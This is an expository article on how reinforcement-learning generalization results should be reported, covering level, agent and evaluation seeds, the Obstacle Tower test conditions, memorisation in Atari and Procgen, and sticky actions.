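# Reporting standards for reinforcement-learning agents tested on fixed environments, held-out seeds and held-out visual themes

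## What is being tested when an agent meets a generated environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can in an environment. Researchers usually test agents in video games and simulated robot tasks and report an average score. They can test an agent in the environment where it trained, in new environments of the same kind, or in new environments that also look different. These tests support different conclusions, even when the scores are the same. A reporting standard sets out what a paper must state so that readers can tell which test produced the score and run it again. Most of the protocols in use date from 2018 to 2021, when researchers began to generate test environments by computer in large numbers. In 2025 and 2026, researchers checked these protocols and corrected them in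 places.

### One small game

CoinRun has few enough rules to illustrate all the vocabulary. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built it as a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles between them, some of them moving. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The only reward is a fixed one for collecting the coin.

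An episode is one attempt at a level. It ends when the character reaches the coin, dies, or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. At each step the agent receives an observation (here, the picture on the screen) and responds with an action, such as a jump. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given an observation. A neural network computes those probabilities, and training adjusts the network's weights.

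The return is the total reward collected in one episode. In CoinRun that is either zero or the value of the coin, so the mean return over many episodes, divided by the value of the coin, is the fraction of levels finished. Papers also use a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less. The CoinRun agents trained with a discount of 0.999 per step, so in training a coin reached after 50 steps counted for about 95% of its full value and one reached after 500 steps for about 61%. Because the game itself has no such penalty, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, treat this kind of discount as a setting of the algorithm and ask researchers to report the undiscounted return.

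A training run starts from random weights and continues for a set number of game steps, 256 million in the main CoinRun experiments. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved along the way. Every test of a trained agent is a test of some checkpoint, and one run can produce many. In *Memory or a Clock?*, for example, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained small agents on grid maps for 200,000 steps each and saved the weights every 10,000 steps, starting with the untrained network at step zero.

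An algorithm produces agents. Patterson and colleagues compare the algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each agent to an individual rat in the maze. Just as rats of the same subspecies differ by birth and experience, agents from the same algorithm differ in their initial weights and the observations they receive, so one agent is weak evidence about the algorithm.

Most of the results in this field come from two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO; Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) alternates between playing games with the current policy and making several rounds of updates on those games. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move far from the policy that played them. Rainbow (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) adds six improvements to the deep Q-network, an older method that learns to predict the return from each action and mostly picks the action with the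 highest prediction.

### From a seed to a level

A procedural generator is a program that builds levels from choices that look random, such as how far apart to put the pits, where to place the monsters and which background to draw. The computer makes these choices using a long sequence of numbers, and one starting number, the seed, determines the entire sequence. The same generator with the same seed therefore builds the same level every time, so a researcher can share a thousand levels with a colleague by sending a list of a thousand integers.

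CoinRun can generate levels from 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion. In one experiment, Cobbe and colleagues gave an agent a new level in every episode. The agent saw roughly two million levels during training, about one in two thousand of those available, so a random test level was almost certainly one it had not seen.

Each game in the older Atari benchmark is one hand-made environment that the agent meets repeatedly, so a high score does not show whether the agent has learned a skill or memorised a particular run of moves. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) raises this question about the whole Atari suite. Procgen, a set of 16 small games including CoinRun, extended the use of generated environments. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) reports that Procgen's generators vary the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects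 appear. The generators do not guarantee that every level is solvable, so even a perfect player might fall slightly short of the maximum score, though Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of levels are solvable.

The number of levels and the starting seed determine which Procgen levels are used. OpenAI's published training code uses 500 levels for the standard set, and starting at seed 1,000 gives a different 500. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses a common current setup, training the agent on levels 0 to 199 and testing it on an unlimited stream of levels from 200 onwards.

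The number of seeds can overstate the variety of levels. Two seeds can produce the same level, especially in a small world. Reveron-Fonseca's maps measure seven cells by seven, and the study compares the physical layout of every map, as well as its seed number, and removes repeats within and between the training and test sets. Levels with different layouts can still share a feature. All 4.3 billion CoinRun levels have the coin at the right-hand end, so testing on more of them cannot show how an agent would behave if the coin were somewhere else. Adding test levels makes the estimate of performance more precise only for the generator that produced them.

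### Three kinds of seed

Random numbers determine more than the levels, and most of the confusion in published protocols comes from using "seed" to mean different things.

- The *level seed* is the number from which the generator builds a particular level.
- The *agent seed* fixes the random choices of one training run. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiments these are the initial weights, the order in which the agent visits its training maps, and the actions it samples while learning.
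- The *evaluation seed* fixes the random choices made during testing, such as the actions a finished agent samples and the draw of test levels.

*GzDRL* (2026), which describes a training framework for the Gazebo robot simulator, demonstrates the effect of the agent seed. Five training runs of a hovering task with the same agent seed produced identical weights at every checkpoint and an identical final return of 18.43. Five runs that differed only in agent seed shared no checkpoint, and their final returns averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27.

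The evaluation seed still matters after training. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, froze trained Atari agents and had each play 100 games. The scores of a single frozen agent often spread widely. For one algorithm on the game Q\*bert, they fell into two clusters, and the average, about 2,425, was among the scores that the agents obtained least often. In a generated game, the spread depends on whether the tested agent samples from its action probabilities or always takes the most probable action. Once the seed has fixed a Procgen level, the level contains no further chance events. An agent that always takes its most probable action will therefore play the same level identically every time, so five evaluation seeds on that level give five copies of one episode.

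Now suppose a paper gives a CoinRun score as "the mean over five seeds". The phrase fits three experiments.

| The five seeds are | What differs between the five results | What stays the same | What the spread describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent seeds | five separately trained agents | training levels and test levels | how far the outcome of the algorithm depends on luck in training |
| level seeds | five test levels | one trained agent | how far that agent's success depends on the level |
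| evaluation seeds | the actions sampled in five attempts | one trained agent and one level | how consistently that agent plays that level |

Only the first experiment provides evidence about the algorithm. With one episode per seed, the other two can produce only six different averages in CoinRun, from no coins in five attempts to five in five. In the first experiment, the average can cover thousands of levels for each of the five agents.

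This ambiguity appears in published papers. *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019), which presents a 3D game in which the agent climbs a generated tower, uses five seeds for timing the simulator, five for the agents' initial weights, and five for the unseen towers. Its instructions for testing on a single tower describe the five seeds as the agent's and then, one sentence later, as those the generator uses to define the tower. The CoinRun paper is clearer, but its usage also shifts. Its experiment on the number of training levels is repeated five times with a new set of training levels each time, so the spread reflects luck both in training and in the choice of levels. A later comparison of network designs uses the same 500 training levels in all three repetitions, so the spread reflects training alone.

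A protocol can easily keep training, validation and test seeds separate. *TANDEM* (2026), on training several agents together, assigns level seeds from 301 upwards to training (about 12,000 worlds), seeds from 100 upwards to the validation curves that track progress, and seeds 201 to 300 to the reported scores. A separate agent seed, 42, fixes the initial weights, the sampled actions and the order of the training data. The design's weakness is that it tests only one trained policy per method, though on a hundred worlds, so the paper limits its comparisons to the policies that this agent seed produced.

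### The family of levels as one mathematical object

The usual model of a single environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a distribution of starting states. A generator produces a family of these processes. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) extends the model to such families, using the example of a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device. These traits stay fixed during a visit and determine how the visitor responds, but they may be unknown to the site. Hallak and colleagues call such a fixed, hidden parameter the context.

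Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to generated levels. In lightly simplified notation, a contextual Markov decision process is

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, O, r, T, C, \phi, p(s \mid c), p(c)),$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the actions, $O$ the possible observations, $r$ the reward function and $T$ the rule for the next state. $C$ is the set of contexts, and $p(c)$ gives the probability of each. The function $\phi$ turns a state and a context into what the agent sees, and $p(s \mid c)$ is the distribution of starting states within a context. The context $c$ selects the level and stays the same for the whole episode. In CoinRun, $c$ is the level seed. In an environment with more settings it can have several parts, for instance a level seed, a visual theme (the set of textures, shapes and colours in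 which a level is drawn) and a difficulty.

Training uses one set of contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$, and testing uses another, $C_{\text{test}}$. Let $R(\pi, c)$ be the average return that policy $\pi$ would earn over endlessly many episodes in context $c$. The quantity that a test score estimates is then

$$J(\pi, C_{\text{test}}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid C_{\text{test}})}\big[R(\pi, c)\big],$$

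the expected return when someone draws a context at random from the test set and lets the agent play. Nobody can compute it exactly, so researchers play $n$ episodes, each in a context drawn from $C_{\text{test}}$, and average the returns. Each data point in the CoinRun curves rests on 10,000 such episodes per agent.

Each of the three kinds of seed enters this expression in a different place. The level seed is part of $c$. The evaluation seed affects which contexts the tester draws and which actions the policy samples within $R(\pi, c)$. Kirk and colleagues exclude chance within an episode from the context because, they argue, nobody gets to choose it in the real world. The agent seed is implicit in $\pi$, because a different training run would have produced a different policy. A claim about PPO, rather than about one network it produced, therefore concerns the average of $J(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$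 over agent seeds.

The choice of $C_{\text{test}}$ determines what is being tested. If it equals $C_{\text{train}}$, the score is a fixed-environment result. If it contains other contexts from the same distribution, the agent is tested on held-out levels. If its contexts have a theme that appears nowhere in $C_{\text{train}}$, the agent is tested on a held-out theme as well. Obstacle Tower's three test conditions follow this division. In Procgen, one seed determines both layout and artwork, so it is hard to change only the artwork. Kirk and colleagues criticize benchmarks that rely on seeds alone for this reason, and recommend generators with some settings that the experimenter can control directly.

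### Zero-shot testing and the generalization gap

In a zero-shot test, the agent receives no training on the test levels and no data from them beforehand, and its weights stay frozen while it plays. An earlier benchmark built on *Sonic the Hedgehog* instead allowed agents a million steps of further learning on the test levels. An agent with a memory can adjust its behaviour within an episode and still meet the zero-shot rule, provided the memory starts empty each episode, as it does for Reveron-Fonseca's agents.

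The generalization gap is the mean return on training levels minus the mean return on held-out levels:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

A hypothetical CoinRun agent that finishes 90% of its training levels and 70% of held-out ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. Another that finishes 72% and 70% has a gap of 2 points but is no better at new levels. An agent that presses buttons at random has a gap of about zero, which is why Kirk and colleagues want the gap reported beside the test return, not in place of it. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, adds that neither figure means much until the paper states which action rule and checkpoint produced it, and what random play would have scored on the same levels.

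### Two demands on a report

Juliani and colleagues ask that evaluation be "as reproducible and interpretable as possible", and these are separate demands. Other people need the seeds, the checkpoint and the test code to repeat the test. To tell what claim the number supports, a reader needs to know how $C_{\text{train}}$ relates to $C_{\text{test}}$.

A test episode can be repeatable but not new to the agent, or the reverse, and *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) has an example of each. Its driving agents are tested on evaluation seeds 10,000 to 10,049, which anyone can reuse. These seeds look far from any used in training, but the simulator maps them back onto the pool of training scenarios. Readers can tell that the scores come from familiar scenarios only because the paper states this. In its experiments with the Bullet physics simulator, a seed does not reproduce a starting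 position, so nobody can replay an individual test episode. The paper advises anyone repeating the work to aim for the average of each training run and the published interval around it.

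## What do the three Obstacle Tower conditions measure?

Juliani and colleagues built the tower-climbing game Obstacle Tower to test whether agents can handle towers they have not seen before. They defined separate test procedures for a familiar tower, for new towers, and for new towers that also look different. They tested trained agents and human players under all three.

### How the tower works

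An episode is one climb, which starts on floor zero and ends when the character hits a hazard such as a pit or an enemy, runs out of time, or reaches the top. Finishing a floor or picking up a time orb adds time to the clock. Higher floors have more complicated layouts, with keys to find for locked doors and blocks to push into place. At each step the agent receives a colour picture of the scene, the number of keys it holds and the time left. It then picks one of 54 actions, which combine moving forwards or backwards, moving sideways, turning the camera and jumping.

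The game has two reward schemes. The sparse scheme gives a reward of 1 only for finishing a floor. The dense scheme adds 0.1 for opening a door, solving a puzzle or picking up a key. Juliani and colleagues trained on the dense scheme because their agents learned little on the sparse one. But their results tables list the number of floors solved, so the scores below are not returns.

One level seed determines a whole tower, so a tower counts as one level however many floors it has. For each floor, the generator makes a plan (find the key, solve the puzzle, unlock the door, reach the stairs), lays it out as a grid of rooms, and fills the rooms from templates. It also chooses the lighting and one of five visual themes: Ancient, Moorish, Industrial, Modern or Future.

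Platforms and enemies in Obstacle Tower move partly by chance, so the seed does not fully determine a climb as it does in Procgen. The same agent can get different results on the same tower even if it always takes its most probable action.

### The protocol

Juliani and colleagues define the three conditions as follows.

- *No generalization.* Researchers test the agent on a single fixed tower. They should state explicitly that the tower was fixed, and they should report performance on five "random seeds of the dynamics of the agent".
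- *Weak generalization.* The agent trains on a fixed set of 100 towers. It then plays five randomly selected towers from outside that set. Each evaluation runs five times, with different seeds for the dynamics of the agent, which here means the initial weights of its networks.
- *Strong generalization.* All the weak requirements apply, and the test towers also have a visual theme that never appeared in training. In the 2019 experiments the training themes were Ancient and Moorish, and the test theme was Industrial.

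They recommend the weak and strong tests because the game is meant to test generalization. Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release* equates weak generalization with testing within the training distribution and strong generalization with testing outside it. New towers in the weak test follow the same generation rules as the training towers, while the strong test changes one of the rules.

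### What the agents scored

Juliani and colleagues trained PPO and Rainbow each in two ways, on one tower ("fixed") and on 100 towers ("varied"), for 20 million steps. They kept each software library's default settings for Atari games. PPO gathered experience from 50 copies of the game at once and Rainbow from one. The game was version 1.0, which had 25 floors.

They then tested all four kinds of agent in all three conditions. Each entry is the mean number of floors solved per episode, with the standard deviation in brackets.

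| Test condition | Rainbow, 1 training tower | Rainbow, 100 training towers | PPO, 1 training tower | PPO, 100 training towers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generalization | 7.0 (0.0) | 4.8 (0.4) | 5.0 (0.0) | 1.0 (0.0) |
| Weak generalization | 1.0 (0.7) | 3.4 (1.1) | 1.2 (0.4) | 0.8 (0.4) |
| Strong generalization | 0.6 (0.0) | 0.8 (0.8) | 0.6 (0.8) | 0.6 (0.5) |

Several of these scores stop at or just below five because locked doors first appear on floor 5. To pass it, an agent has to find a key in one room and bring it to a door in another. Juliani and colleagues suspect that their agents failed there because they had no long-term memory to remember which doors they had found locked. Rainbow got past floor 5 only when it trained on a single tower. Juliani and colleagues attribute this to memorising the route to the key and the door, which would also explain why the same agent solved only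 one floor on average in new towers.

The PPO scores probably depend heavily on the settings. Booth (2019), in *PPO Dash*, tried to reproduce the PPO baseline and averaged 1.21 floors over three runs of 10 million steps. Cutting the available actions from 54 to 8, with everything else unchanged, raised the average to 4.49. The low PPO figures in the table come from PPO runs with Atari settings and a large set of actions, many of them redundant in this game, so they are weak evidence that PPO generalizes worse than Rainbow.

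### Which comparison isolates which change

The no-generalization and weak rows use the same visual themes but different towers. For the agents trained on one tower, the difference between the two rows is a generalization gap of 6.0 floors for Rainbow (7.0 minus 1.0) and 3.8 floors for PPO (5.0 minus 1.2). Because these agents lost most of their score when the layout changed, their fixed-environment results were evidence that they had learned that tower, but almost no evidence that they could climb another one.

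The same subtraction is harder to interpret for agents that trained on 100 towers. Their score in the no-generalization row comes from one tower, and Juliani and colleagues do not say whether that tower was among the 100. If it was, Rainbow's 4.8 is its score on a single training tower, which may have been easier or harder than the rest, so the difference of 1.4 floors between 4.8 and 3.4 is only a rough estimate of the generalization gap. A proper estimate needs the average over all 100 training towers, or over a random sample of them. PPO's difference is just 0.2 floors, but that agent had barely learned to climb, so its score could not fall much.

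The weak row shows the effect of training on more towers. Rainbow's score on new towers rose from 1.0 floors to 3.4 when it trained on 100 towers instead of one. PPO's fell from 1.2 to 0.8, a difference too small to interpret. Juliani and colleagues suggest that Rainbow benefits because it learns from a store of old experience, and so from more diverse situations than PPO, but they did not test this.

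Moving from the weak row to the strong row changes the theme. Only Rainbow with 100 training towers scored high enough in the weak row for the effect of this change to show, falling from 3.4 floors to 0.8. The other three agents were already at 1.2 or below. Rainbow with one training tower fell from 7.0 floors to 1.0 when the layout changed, then to 0.6 when the theme changed. It could barely finish a floor before the theme changed, so its score had little room to fall, and the smaller second drop doesn't show that a new theme matters less than a new layout.

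Even the clearest of these comparisons, the fall from 3.4 to 0.8, isolates the effect of the theme only if the strong test used the same five tower layouts as the weak test and changed nothing but the theme. Juliani and colleagues do not say whether they reused the seeds. If they drew five new towers, some of the difference could come from the new layouts, but the theme is still the most likely cause of such a large fall.

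It is also unclear how many themes the agents saw in training. Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues (2020) explain in *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* that a standard tower shows only the Ancient theme until floor 10, where Moorish floors start to appear among the Ancient ones. The 2019 agents solved fewer than ten floors in training. If version 1.0 followed the same schedule, as the sample pictures in an early version of the 2019 paper suggest, those agents trained on Ancient alone, even though the protocol lists two training themes. The strong test would then measure how agents trained on one theme perform on another. Pleines and colleagues later trained agents with three themes appearing from the ground floor up, and performance still dropped steeply on unseen themes.

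Juliani and colleagues also do not report how uniformly random actions score on the same towers. The early floors have no locked doors, so random play might finish one occasionally. If random play averaged 0.6 floors, all four agents would have been at or near chance on the new theme, but if it averaged zero, they would have kept a little of their skill. Keshari found chance-level performance on the Procgen game Heist, where agents did no better than random play on new levels even after 25 million steps of training.

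### The human players

Fifteen Unity employees with no particular background in similar games volunteered as a human comparison. Their "training" was the first five minutes of play, and a test phase followed. The last column gives the highest floor any participant reached in the test.

| Condition | Training | Test | Best in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generalization | 15.2 (2.9) | 15.2 (2.9) | 22 |
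| Weak generalization | 12.3 (2.9) | 15.6 (3.5) | 21 |
| Strong generalization | 12 (6.8) | 9.3 (3.1) | 20 |

People did far better than the agents. Their lowest test average, 9.3 floors on a new theme, is above the best agent average in any condition, 7.0 floors on a memorised tower. People had no trouble with new towers in a familiar style, but they averaged six floors fewer in the strong test, which used a new theme, than in the weak test. Juliani and colleagues call this performing "slightly worse", which understates a drop of about 40%.

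The human and agent scores come from different kinds of test, because the agents' weights were frozen while the people kept learning as they played. Juliani and colleagues attribute the rise in human scores from 12.3 to 15.6 floors in the weak condition to this learning. People also already knew about doors and keys from everyday life. The human scores are therefore a useful target, but they are not zero-shot results.

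Juliani and colleagues report that people in the human study improved between training and test in both the no-generalization and weak conditions, yet the training and test entries for no generalization are identical, including the spread. They also conclude that Rainbow generalized worse than even the worst human player, but readers can't check this because the paper gives only averages, spreads and maximums, not the lowest human score.

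They also don't explain how they divided the fifteen people among the conditions. In the strong row, someone reached floor 20, while the average was 9.3 and the spread was 3.1. If that climb was one of the episodes behind the average, the condition must have had at least a dozen players, nearly all of whom reached about floor eight or nine. Some of the fifteen must then have played in more than one condition, and they would have carried skills from one to the next. Alternatively, the 20 is someone's best result from several attempts, while the average comes from single attempts. The whole table should be read differently depending on which explanation is right, and a sentence on the design would have made that clear.

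### Whose seeds, and whose spread?

Juliani and colleagues wanted evaluation to be reproducible and interpretable. Their own agent results fall short of both goals, mostly because the paper omits details about seeds.

In the weak condition, Juliani and colleagues define the seeds for the dynamics of the agent as those that set the initial weights. Initial weights matter only at the start of training, so running a test five times with different initial weights means training five agents. In the no-generalization condition, they use the same phrase but describe the seeds as those that generate the tower. Five such seeds would produce five towers, but the condition by definition uses only one. The sentence about tower generation was not in an earlier workshop version of the paper, and adding it to the conference version made an incomplete instruction contradictory.

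The spread might reflect only luck in training, or it might also reflect how easy each tower happened to be. A reader who sees only a mean and a spread cannot tell which.

The results table has the same problem. Its caption describes the entries as the mean and standard deviation of the number of floors solved "in a single episode". Juliani and colleagues do not say how many episodes they ran, how many agents they trained or how many towers each entry covers. The standard deviation of 1.1 around Rainbow's mean of 3.4 floors could come from one agent on five towers, five agents on one tower each, or a mixture.

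Each mean in the agent table probably rests on five scores, although the protocol calls for 25 (five evaluations on each of five towers). An agent solves a whole number of floors in an episode, so the average of five scores is always a multiple of 0.2, as is every mean in the table. Averages of 25 scores, rounded to one decimal place, would have an odd tenths digit, as in 0.7 or 3.3, about 40% of the time. Three of the entries are whole numbers with no spread. If the other nine were averages of 25 scores, the chance that none would have an odd tenths digit is about one in a hundred. Five episodes of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 floors, for example, give a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.1, which matches an entry in the table.

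With five scores per entry, a difference of 0.2 is one floor in one episode, so small differences are weak evidence. PPO with 100 training towers fell from 0.8 to 0.6 on the new theme, which would be one floor fewer over five climbs. Juliani and colleagues write that agents in both training conditions did "significantly worse" in the strong test, but they report no statistical test, and only one of the four columns shows a large fall. That column is Rainbow with 100 training towers, where the totals over five climbs would be 17 floors in the weak test and 4 in the strong test.

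The published value for that weak test also changed, from 3.2 floors in the first version, which Booth quotes, to 3.4 in the conference version, with the same spread of 1.1. The difference is again equal to one floor in one of five episodes. It doesn't affect the conclusion, but anyone comparing a new method with "the Rainbow baseline" should say which number they used.

The strong-test entry for Rainbow with one training tower, a mean of 0.6 with a spread of 0.0, cannot be right as described. A spread of zero means that every episode had the same score, but no episode can end with 0.6 floors solved. Whole-number scores that average 0.6 must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.5. In the same row, PPO with 100 training towers has a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.5, which is what five episodes would give if three ended with one floor solved and two with none.

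The impossible entry appears in both the conference version and the final preprint. It may be a misprint, or the spread could be over something other than episodes. If an agent played the same five towers several times and got the same results each time, its average would be 0.6 in every round and the spread over rounds would be zero. But then the spread in the entry above it, 1.0 with a spread of 0.7, would have to be calculated differently. Without the individual scores, nobody outside the project can tell which explanation is correct.

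The other zeros in the table are possible. An agent that always solves five floors of a fixed tower and then fails at the first locked door would produce PPO's 5.0 with no spread. Unity's *Obstacle Tower Challenge is live* calls the no-generalization condition a "deterministic version" of the game, but this cannot be strictly true, because platforms and enemies move partly by chance. Rainbow's 4.8 in that row has a spread of 0.4 on what should be a single tower, so the game, the agent's choice of actions or the trained agent itself varied between scores.

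### How other researchers interpreted "five times"

Other researchers adopted the weak condition and had to decide for themselves what it means to evaluate "five times". Read literally, it requires five training runs, which take a long time. Juliani and colleagues measured the simulator at about 100 agent steps per second on the lowest floor. Rainbow used a single copy of the simulator, so 20 million steps at that speed would take about 55 hours, not counting time for learning.

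Booth treated the five evaluations as repeated attempts by one trained agent. The agent played each held-out tower five times, and the score was the average of all the attempts. Results on some towers varied widely between attempts, so the average gave a better idea of the policy's quality. This makes one agent's score more reliable, but it doesn't measure how much that score depends on luck in training. The paper's list of seeds is also unclear, because it describes "five seeds" as seeds 100–105, which is six towers if both ends count.

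*Integrating Distributed Architectures in Highly Modular RL Libraries* (2020) follows the protocol's numbers more closely, training on seeds 0 to 99 and testing on seeds 1001 to 1005. But the researchers made five attempts at the five test towers and kept the highest average. They also tested saved checkpoints throughout training, and their headline figure, 23.6 floors, is the maximum. Taking the best of several noisy results raises the score even if the agent has not improved.

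They compare the 23.6 with 19.4, the winning score in Unity's public challenge, which the organisers measured on five hidden towers. The two scores therefore come from different towers and were counted differently. The agent's test curve stays consistently above 19.4 late in training, so the agent was probably better than the winner's, but we can't tell from the two scores how much better.

The strong condition was used less at first, partly because few people could run it. According to Unity's *Obstacle Tower Challenge round 2 begins today*, the original release let users choose only the starting floor and the seed. Version 2.0 added control over the theme but also raised the tower from 25 floors to 100. Outside researchers who wanted to repeat the 2019 theme test therefore had to use a game with different contents from the one that produced the published scores. Unity left the theme test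 out of its challenge because its baseline agents had performed "catastrophically" on the unseen theme.

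## What can a score on a fixed environment show?

A score on a fixed environment shows how much reward an agent collects on levels it has already practised, but not how it collects that reward. This is why the scores of agents trained on a single tower in Obstacle Tower could not be used to predict how badly they would do in new towers.

### Memorising a level

Researchers usually run Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment, a program that imitates the old console. In its original form, every game starts in the same state and the same sequence of actions always has the same result. An agent can therefore score well by finding one good sequence of button presses and repeating it, without using what is on the screen.

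Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, show that an algorithm can score well on a fixed game by memorizing actions. Their example, the Brute, stores every sequence of actions it has tried in a tree, along with the rewards that followed. Because the game contains no chance events, one try is enough to learn what an action leads to at a given point. The Brute replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, about twice the 3,501 of the deep Q-network (DQN). An earlier comparison, with a different protocol, put the Brute ahead of the best learning method in 45 of 55 games.

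Neural networks use the picture, but they can still memorise. If neither the game nor the agent's rule for choosing actions involves chance, every episode is identical. Two agents that choose the same actions for the pictures in that episode therefore get the same score, even if one can play any level and the other can play only this one.

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a network can memorise when there is nothing else to learn. Their agents moved through small grid mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones, for a maximum return of 2.1. In one version, the signs of the rewards were set at random for each training maze, so an object that was good in one maze could be bad in the next. The best agents still averaged 2.1 on 10 training mazes, 2.0 on 1,000 and about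 1.2 on 10,000, whereas random play should give a negative return. On new mazes with ordinary rewards, all of these agents scored below zero.

An agent that memorises its training level can do worse than random play on other levels. Justesen and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on a single level of a game based on *Zelda*. The agents came close to the maximum score on that level but often scored below random play on others.

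### The Procgen experiment with a fixed sequence of levels

An Atari player also plays the game's levels in a fixed order. Cobbe and colleagues recreated this fixed order in Procgen, where they could test the trained agents on new levels.

A Procgen agent normally plays a randomly drawn level in each episode. In this experiment, every training episode began on the same first level. An agent that finished a level moved on to the next one in a fixed order, and the episode ended at its first failure. The sequence was endless, but agents rarely got past the 20th level in any of the 16 games. Cobbe and colleagues ran four agent seeds per game and used the easy difficulty setting because this kind of training would have been too slow on the hard one. For the test, they kept the rules and the difficulty but drew the sequence of levels at random.

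In most games, the agents became competent on the first several training levels, which Cobbe and colleagues describe as "an illusion of meaningful progress". The test showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general. An agent has to finish one level to see the next, so most of its practice goes into the first few. Its training curve can climb from level 3 to level 12 because it has learned twelve particular levels one after another, without becoming more skilled at the game in general.

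The drop in return exaggerates the difference in skill per level, because the return in this experiment covers a whole run of levels. An agent that could finish half of all new levels would complete only one per episode on average before failing, while an agent that could finish 90% would complete nine. The experiment shows that Atari agents' training scores would look much the same if they had memorised their games, but it cannot show that they have.

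### Sticky actions and random starts

Atari researchers tried to solve the problem by adding chance to the game. Machado and colleagues recommend *sticky actions*. At each step, the environment ignores the agent's new action $a_t$ with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the previous one:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

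"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" tests agents with sticky actions, where the game repeats the previous action with probability $\varsigma$, set to 0.25, instead of taking the agent's new one. A memorised list of button presses soon stops matching the state of the game, while an agent that reacts to the screen can correct itself. The paper reports results for the Brute and DQN, each trained for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions, and the average scores clearly distinguished the two agents.

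| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The older remedy was to vary the start of the game. In one version, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps, usually up to 30, before playing. In another, it takes over from a point in a recorded human game. Machado and colleagues object that everything after the start remains deterministic, so methods like the Brute still work. A wait of up to 30 steps gives at most 31 starting points, so an agent could memorise a sequence of actions for each. In Freeway, waiting at the start has no effect.

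Scores with and without sticky actions are not interchangeable. In *Dopamine* (2018), a paper on a software framework for reinforcement-learning research, DQN and Rainbow usually scored lower with sticky actions, although Rainbow scored higher with them in Space Invaders. Rainbow outperformed DQN in both settings. A paper should therefore state whether it used sticky actions, even when the ranking of agents would be the same either way.

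Sticky actions expose agents that ignore the screen, but not agents that have memorised a level. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10 ordinary mazes, and the agents' scores stayed high when they were retested on the same mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions, or both. The same kind of agent scored 2.1 on its training mazes but about −0.1 on new ones, while agents trained on 10,000 mazes still scored 2.1 on new mazes. No level of stickiness clearly separated the two groups.

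A repeated action leaves the agent a square or so from where it would otherwise be, in a maze whose walls and objects it has already learned. A random start also places it somewhere in that same maze. In the notation of the contextual Markov decision process, both techniques add randomness to the return $R(\pi, c)$ but leave the context $c$ unchanged. Using them during training raised held-out scores only slightly, and the agents could still memorise mazes with random rewards almost perfectly.

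### Atari agents on modified games

Atari has no level generator, so researchers who want to test for memorisation have to alter the games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, did this by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game ran. Their HackAtari collection has more than 224 variations of 33 games, most of which make the game easier or change only its appearance. The agents had trained on the original games with sticky actions, and the tests used both sticky actions and random starts, so the study shows weaknesses that those precautions miss.

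In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can aim by watching the paddle. One variation freezes the opponent after it returns the ball. This makes the opponent easier to beat, but it also removes the cue. To compare games, Blüml and colleagues computed a performance change,

$$\text{PC} = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|},$$

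where $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ the random floor, each measured on the modified and the original game. A value of −100% means that the agent does no better than random play on the modified game.

IMPALA, an algorithm that learns from many copies of a game in parallel, lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games when tested on one variation of each. The other pixel-based algorithms lost more. When the character in Amidar became a paint roller, PPO's score fell from 1,052 to 271 and DQN's from 867 to 71.

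About 130 people played the same 15 pairs of games, and they scored higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of them. Their scores fell slightly on Bank Heist and more on Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze. This is good evidence that most of the variations are not harder than the originals. But everyone played the variation after up to half an hour of practice on the original, and could keep learning during the test, so the size of the human gains is less informative than their direction.

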